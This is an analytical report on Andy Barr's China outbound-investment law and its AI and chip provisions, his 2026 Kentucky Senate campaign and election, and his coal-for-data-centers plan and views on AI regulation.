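In December 2025, as the measure was about to become law, Barr promised to stop the flow of "capital and know-how," according to his office. He said that American investors were still "the primary source of global investment capital" for the Chinese technology sectors that mattered most, although two years earlier he had signed a letter saying that China did not depend on American capital at all.

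Both claims could be true if "global" means foreign, because Americans could be the largest foreign investors in a sector that China mostly funds itself. But the policies Barr drew from them are hard to reconcile. In 2023 he wanted Americans on the boards of Chinese companies and thought investment limits didn't address the real problem, but by 2025 he wanted to keep American money and expertise out of those companies.

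The select committee's investigations, which Rep. Andy Barr's office (2024) summarized when he introduced the COINS bill, support parts of both positions. The committee found that American venture capital firms had put more than $1.9 billion into Chinese AI companies that supported the military or human rights abuses. At least another $1.2 billion had gone into China's semiconductor industry. The total is about a twentieth of 1 percent of the $6 trillion in reserves mentioned in the 2023 letter, so the Chinese state could easily have replaced the money.

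But start-ups cannot draw on the national reserves, and $1.9 billion is a lot of money for young AI companies. Experienced investors also bring advice and contacts. The figures therefore undermine the letter's suggestion that American investment hardly mattered. They do not prove that Americans were the main source of capital, however, because they do not show how much Chinese and other foreign investors put in.

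The committee's largest figure is weaker evidence. The committee found that index providers and asset managers had helped steer more than $6.5 billion into 63 Chinese companies that the US government had blacklisted. But when an index fund buys existing shares, the money goes to the seller, not the company. The company may still benefit, because demand for its shares can make it cheaper to raise new money.

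### Enactment in December 2025

Export Compliance Daily's *Trump Admin Continues to Study Outbound Investment Bill, Official Says* reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Barr at a hearing on 7 May 2025 that the administration wanted "a bit more time" to finish its own review. Barr argued for limits by citing a reported $75 million American-led investment in Manus AI. He said the Chinese start-up was developing "militarized artificial intelligence," though it is best known for a general-purpose AI agent.

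The Senate put a measure by Cornyn and Catherine Cortez Masto, a Nevada Democrat, into its version of the next NDAA. Mueller (2025), in *House Republicans draft new China investment curbs*, reported that by late October House Republicans were redrafting Barr's bill to include Treasury's comments. One person involved in the talks told Mueller that "everyone's actually working together," unlike in McHenry's time. Congress passed the compromise in December 2025, and Trump signed it on the 18th as the COINS Act, the name of Barr's earlier bill, though Barr still calls it the FIGHT China Act.

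Barr deserves some of the credit for the law, since House Republicans built their draft on his bill. But Cornyn had been working on outbound investment since 2016, and much of the law copies the program that Biden ordered in 2023. The law expires after seven years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026), though Barr's office said it would make Trump's investment policy permanent.

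His office also called the measure "the strongest sanctions ever passed by Congress on China," which is hard to accept. According to the law firm Covington, Congress removed the full blocking sanctions that were in earlier versions of the bill. The final version allows but does not require the president to ban Americans from buying significant amounts of a company's shares or debt. Covington thinks these provisions mostly repeat powers the president already had.

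### What the law covers

The COINS Act applies to China, including Hong Kong and Macau, and to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under the Maduro regime. It covers semiconductors, AI, quantum technologies, supercomputing and hypersonic systems such as missiles. Treasury can add other technologies.

Treasury must require Americans to report certain investments in these fields and may ban the more sensitive ones. The statute does not define the technologies closely. It lists "advanced" semiconductor technology among those subject to a possible ban and semiconductor technology in general among those requiring notice, but it puts "artificial intelligence systems" on both lists without distinction. Barr had said he wanted to "clearly define technologies" and give investors certainty, but Congress removed the technical definitions from his bill and left them to Treasury.

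It also gave Treasury a large budget for the job. Clifford Chance's *The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act* (2025) puts it at $150 million a year for two years, compared with about $45 million in 2025 for screening foreign investment in the United States. In the 2023 letter, Barr and his colleagues had complained that the Senate's much milder rule would create "a new bureaucracy."

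The exceptions are broad and include publicly traded securities, funds registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission, certain passive stakes in investment funds, and services such as bank lending and underwriting. An American index fund can therefore keep buying most Chinese shares unless the president uses the separate sanctions power. Most of the $6.5 billion in index investments that Barr's office cited again as the bill passed falls under these exceptions.

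The rule that took effect in January 2025 applies until Treasury finishes its new regulations. It bans some deals and requires notice of others, depending partly on how many computing operations a company used to train its AI. On 22 October 2026 Treasury proposed to drop the computing thresholds and ban investment in any Chinese company that develops AI, which Treasury now calls "super intelligence." The table compares the current rule, based on a chart by the law firm Pillsbury, with the proposal, based on Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026).

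| What the Chinese company does | Current rule | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Develops AI intended for military use or mass surveillance | Banned | Banned |
| Trains AI with more than 10^25 operations | Banned | Banned |
| Trains AI with more than 10^23 operations, up to 10^25 | Notice | Banned |
| Develops smaller AI for cybersecurity or controlling robots | Notice | Banned |
| Develops smaller AI for most other purposes | Not covered | Banned |
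| Makes advanced logic chips (16/14 nanometers or less) | Banned | Banned |
| Designs, makes or packages less advanced chips | Notice | Notice, but with more types banned |

The proposal would also add biotechnology, which Moolenaar and other lawmakers had asked for in February. Treasury is taking comments until 7 December 2026 and must issue a final rule by 13 March 2027, about ten weeks after Barr joins the Senate. Treasury received only about 100 notices of deals in the current program's first 21 months, according to its *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). Americans may be making few such deals or failing to report them.

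### An example: buying into a Chinese AI start-up

Suppose an American venture fund wants to pay $20 million for a 10% stake in a private Shenzhen company and a seat on its board. The company makes customer service software and trained its AI model with 5 × 10^23 operations. It has no military or police customers and is not on any government list.

Under H.R. 760, the fund could have bought the stake. Treasury would have had no grounds to sanction the company just for developing AI. If the company had later started selling surveillance systems to the Chinese police, Treasury could have found that it had significant operations in that sector, and the president would have had to block the company. The fund would then have needed permission to sell its shares or invest more, and American suppliers would have had to stop dealing with the company.

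Under the current Treasury rule, the fund can buy the stake and take the board seat but must report the deal, because the model is above the threshold of 10^23 operations. The rule would ban the investment if the company had used 2 × 10^25 operations, and would not require a report if it had used 5 × 10^22.

The COINS Act lets Treasury either ban an AI investment or only require notice, so the Act alone does not determine whether the fund could invest. The October proposal would bar the investment, however small the model was. If the company later listed its shares on an exchange, the fund could probably buy them there under the exception for publicly traded securities.

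The company might also move its headquarters to Singapore, as Manus did. Treasury then struggled to justify its review of the American investment in Manus, according to Rhodium. The proposed rule would still cover the Shenzhen company if it kept its main business in China or if a Chinese citizen could direct its management.

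## The 2026 Senate campaign and his positions on AI at home

Barr entered the Senate race on 22 April 2025, two months after McConnell said he would not run again. He told the Associated Press he was running because "that is how I can be most helpful to President Trump's mission." Running meant giving up a House seat that looked safe, but he started with $1.85 million in his House campaign account, which he could move to the Senate race. His best-known rival had just over $500,000.

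That rival was Daniel Cameron, a former state attorney general who had lost the 2023 race for governor. A poll for Cameron shortly before Barr's launch put Cameron ahead by 44 percent to 18, according to Louisville Public Media's *U.S. Rep. Andy Barr joins battle for McConnell Senate seat* (2025). Cameron had already run statewide, while Barr had run in only one of Kentucky's six congressional districts, so the early polls probably measured mostly name recognition. The third serious candidate was Nate Morris, a wealthy businessman who ran as a Trump loyalist and had Elon Musk's endorsement.

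### The primary campaign

The candidates competed mainly over who was most loyal to Trump. Ties to McConnell, who had often angered the president, were a liability. Morris's spokesman called Barr "another Mitch McConnell lackey" before Morris had declared his candidacy, and Morris later ran ads in which he threw a cardboard cutout of McConnell into a garbage truck.

Barr had interned for McConnell but left him out of his launch video and played down their past work together. He wanted the party to have room for McConnell-type Republicans but would not call himself one, according to an Associated Press report quoted in WCPO's *Rep. Andy Barr wins Kentucky Republican primary for McConnell's US Senate seat*. The attack over ties to McConnell applied at least as well to Cameron, since McConnell had been his mentor.

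Opponents also attacked Barr over immigration. He had promised in his launch video to deport undocumented immigrants, and he usually answered doubts about his conservatism by citing his support for Trump. Cameron accused him of depending on corporate lobbyists. Barr said Cameron had supported closing a West Virginia coal plant early, and called Morris "worse than the Democrats" for signing a business leaders' pledge on environmental and social goals.

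### Trump's endorsement

Trump ended the three-way race on 1 May 2026. He persuaded Morris to withdraw in return for an ambassadorship and then endorsed Barr, according to WEKU's *Andy Barr wins GOP primary for Senate in Kentucky* (2026). Morris also endorsed Barr.

On 19 May Barr won with 283,833 votes to Cameron's 144,592, according to the Kentucky Secretary of State's *2026 Primary Election Results* (2026). The table compares that result, in percentages, with repeated polls of the race by UpONE Insights, a Republican firm.

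| Date | Barr | Cameron | Morris | Others and undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 21 | 51 | 3 | 25 |
| October 2025 | 25 | 42 | 10 | 23 |
| January 2026 | 27 | 42 | 11 | 20 |
| February 2026 | 29 | 33 | 12 | 26 |
| March 2026 | 26 | 42 | 12 | 20 |
| April 2026 | 33 | 32 | 13 | 22 |
| 9–11 May 2026 | 46 | 27 | 8 | 19 |
| Result, 19 May 2026 | 60.5 | 30.8 | withdrew | 8.7 |

Barr had caught up with Cameron before Trump stepped in. Emerson College, a nonpartisan pollster, had him three points ahead in early February and seven ahead at the end of March.

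Still, the jump after 1 May was much larger than any before it. "Our lead has skyrocketed since then," Barr said the day before the vote (Czar 2026, *Andy Barr wins Republican nomination for U.S. Senate*). Public Opinion Strategies, another Republican firm, had him at 29 percent in mid-March and 43 percent on 3–5 May. Barr and his allies spent $5 million on television ads about the endorsement in the last two weeks, but most of those ads could not have aired by the time of the May poll, so the news of the endorsement itself probably moved many voters.

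The effect of the endorsement is harder to separate from that of Morris's withdrawal, which came on the same day. Morris's share fell by only 5 points between UpONE's last two polls while Barr's rose by 13, so Morris's supporters can account for less than half of Barr's gain. But in April they made up 13 percent of the electorate in a race with a one-point gap, enough to give Cameron the nomination if most of them had gone to him. Barr might well have won narrowly without Trump's help, but he probably would not have won by 30 points.

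### Campaign money and Leading the Future

Barr's campaign and allied groups spent at least $27 million on ads in the primary, by WEKU's count, while Cameron spent less than $1 million. Total spending passed $50 million, so more than $20 million must have come from Morris, groups supporting him and others.

Much of Barr's advantage came from outside groups. His own campaign spent $9.6 million in total up to 30 June, so his allies probably paid for at least $17 million of the ads. Keep America Great PAC was one of the groups supporting him. Win It Back, which has ties to the conservative Club for Growth, opposed him.

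The AI industry contributed a small part of the total. Leading the Future, a super PAC with close ties to OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, can raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate its spending with a candidate. Just after the primary, Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky* reported that the group had announced $750,000 to support Barr from the primary through the general election. That is less than 3 percent of what Barr's side spent on primary ads alone, so it is unlikely to have decided the nomination.

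Leading the Future and its affiliated nonprofit planned to spend $140 million on the 2026 midterms. They were looking for allies in the next Congress to help pass one national framework for AI in place of separate state rules. They had backed winning Republicans in Texas, North Carolina and Georgia, as well as a few Democrats. Supporting a likely senator from a Republican state was therefore a fairly cheap way to get him to listen, whether or not he already agreed with them.

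### The general election

Barr's Democratic opponent was Charles Booker, a progressive former state representative who had been the party's Senate nominee in 2022. Booker won the nomination over Amy McGrath, whom Barr had narrowly beaten in 2018. On primary night Barr compared Booker to Zohran Mamdani, the democratic socialist mayor of New York.

Kentucky had not elected a Democratic senator since 1992, and forecasters rated the seat safe or likely Republican throughout the final weeks. By mid-October Barr had raised $12.5 million to Booker's $1.9 million. A Democratic poll in late August showed Barr ahead 49 percent to 40. On election night ABC News projected his victory less than two hours after Kentucky's last polls closed, according to Schramm (2026), *Republican Andy Barr to fill Sen. Mitch McConnell’s seat*.

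Barr received 784,869 votes (55.0 percent) to Booker's 612,357 (42.9 percent). Christopher Campbell of the Kentucky Party took most of the rest. Barr won comfortably, by 12 points, but McConnell had won the same seat by more than 19 in 2020. Democrats gained Senate seats across the country in 2026, so a bad year for Republicans probably explains at least part of the difference.

### Coal for the AI boom

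Barr's main domestic proposal on AI was to power data centers with coal. Data centers house the computers that companies use to train and run AI, and they need large amounts of electricity day and night. Barr presented his plan in early January 2026 in Lynch, a coal town in Harlan County.

Barr for Senate's *Andy Barr’s Plan to Revive Coal Jobs* (2026) lists support for AI data centers among his aims and promises jobs in AI and quantum computing. The plan would reopen coal plants that shut because of regulation, make it harder to close others, and speed up permits for power plants and transmission lines. It would also stop banks from refusing to finance lawful coal projects, similar to his earlier House bill on bank lending. On 14 January his House office posted a video from the Foreign Affairs Committee titled *Barr in HFAC: Kentucky Coal can Boost U.S. in AI Race*.

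Barr argued that only coal could grow fast enough for the United States to keep up with China, which he had targeted in the investment law passed a few weeks earlier. "There is no source of power that can do that," he said in KET's *Barr Campaigns on Coal in Eastern Kentucky*. He said Kentucky already had the miners and the plants, while the country was "decades away from permitting nuclear power plants." He added that coal contains rare earth elements that AI development needs.

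Barr was right that a working coal plant can supply power sooner than a reactor that hasn't been built. Regulators licensed two new reactors in Georgia in 2012, and the second did not enter service until 2024. But those dates also show that permits need not be decades away. The bigger gap in his argument is that it leaves out natural gas, which can also supply power around the clock and has replaced much of the country's coal generation.

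Barr for Senate's *Andy Barr Unveils Plan to Revive Kentucky Coal Jobs* cites federal estimates that electricity demand from AI and data centers could grow tenfold by 2030. KET gave a Department of Energy estimate that demand for data centers would double or triple in two years. Barr's figure is at the high end, since demand would have to keep growing at about the top of that range to reach it.

Barr also promised lower electricity bills. He blamed the Obama and Biden administrations' coal policies for a rise of nearly 60 percent in Kentucky's residential electricity rates since 2009. Consumer prices overall rose by about half over those years, so most of the increase was ordinary inflation. More power on the grid could hold prices down, but reopening old plants and connecting new customers costs money, and Barr does not say in his plan who would pay.

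In January, ArcaMax reported that the head of the Kentucky Waterways Alliance, an environmental group, had warned that households could end up paying for power infrastructure if the AI boom collapsed. During the primary, Cameron said companies that wanted data centers should pay for the extra power generation themselves.

### Data centers and local control

By September, Barr was discussing where to build data centers as well as how to power them. He said they could bring construction jobs and tax revenue to communities that needed them, but that regulations and decisions about them should be left to local governments (Tate, 2026).

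Many of those governments were using their powers to stop construction. In June, Lexington's council voted unanimously to suspend permits, development plans and zoning changes for data centers. In October it extended the moratorium to 31 October 2027, according to the City of Lexington's *Data Centers in Lexington* (2026). Boyle County adopted a one-year pause, and Allen and Daviess counties also imposed moratoriums.

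Residents worried about electricity bills, water and secrecy. Hoptown Chronicle's *Data centers leave imprint on Kentucky elections* reports that the city of Harrodsburg, in Mercer County, objected to a project in neighboring Burgin because it would overwhelm a water line that Harrodsburg supplies. People in the county also complained that officials had kept information from them. Developers of one Kentucky project told PBS that it would recycle its cooling water and would not raise other customers' bills. Supporters hoped for billions of dollars in investment.

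Barr's position let him support the industry without defending any particular project. It is also a reasonable division of labor, because the people near a site bear most of the noise and the strain on water and land. It works less well for electricity, because a county that refuses a building permit still cannot stop a utility from raising its residents' rates to serve a data center in the next county.

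State politicians had begun to deal with that problem. A Republican bill to stop utilities from passing data centers' infrastructure costs on to other customers died on the last day of the 2026 session, according to News From The States. On 6 August Governor Andy Beshear, a Democrat and the son of Barr's former law colleague, issued an executive order requiring companies to show that their data centers will not harm ratepayers (Goodman 2026, *Kentucky Gov. Beshear to require data centers prove no impact on ratepayers*).

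Booker tried to make data centers an issue in the Senate race that same month, according to PBS (2026). In *Local data center battles in Kentucky are contentious*, Niemeyer (2026) had already interviewed a lifelong Republican who planned to leave the party, largely because Trump, Barr and others supported data center expansion. One voter does not prove a trend, and the issue did not prevent Barr from winning statewide.

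Data centers mattered more in local races. *Data centers loomed large in local elections* (Sonka, 2026) found that candidates who opposed them did well in November near proposed sites. State lawmakers are considering new rules for their next session.

### State AI laws, safety testing and advanced AI

Barr's support for local decisions on data centers does not show whether he wants states to regulate AI itself. County zoning rules determine where a company may put its computers, while a state AI law might require the company to test a model, report accidents or tell customers when they are talking to a machine. Someone could consistently want local control over the buildings and a single federal law for the technology.

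Federal preemption, in which a federal law overrides state ones, came up in the primary. Michael Faris, a businessman who finished third with 2.4 percent of the vote, rejected the argument that state AI rules would cripple the country. ArcaMax contrasted Faris's doubts about the industry with the views of the three leading candidates, who included Barr.

The sources consulted contain no statement by Barr on preemption, mandatory safety testing or the risks of advanced AI. In May 2025 he voted for the House version of Trump's tax and spending bill, which would have blocked enforcement of most state AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed that provision. The vote shows that he was willing to accept the ban as part of a large package that almost every House Republican supported, but not that he would vote for it on its own. Leading the Future's money is even weaker evidence of his views, since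 it shows only what the group hoped for from him.

### The move to the Senate

Barr will be one of 19 new senators, the largest incoming class in almost five decades, according to CBS News' *Meet the 19 new senators set to be sworn in* (2026). *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026), by the law firm K&L Gates, reports that Democrats won control of Congress, so Barr will be in the minority. He will give up a subcommittee chairmanship with no prospect of a new one for at least two years.

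A minority senator still has more leverage than a minority House member, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. What Barr can do will depend largely on his committees. A seat on the Banking Committee would let him continue his work on bank regulation and Chinese investment, while one on Energy and Natural Resources would suit his coal plan. The coverage consulted, which runs to early December, reports neither his committee assignments nor any new list of priorities since the election.

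Barr's House seat will go to Zach Dembo, a Democrat. No Democrat had held the 6th district since Barr beat Chandler, and the party's House campaign committee named it as a target on the day Barr announced for the Senate. Barr also lost the district to Booker in the Senate race, by 50 percent to 48, although he had usually won re-election to the House there easily.
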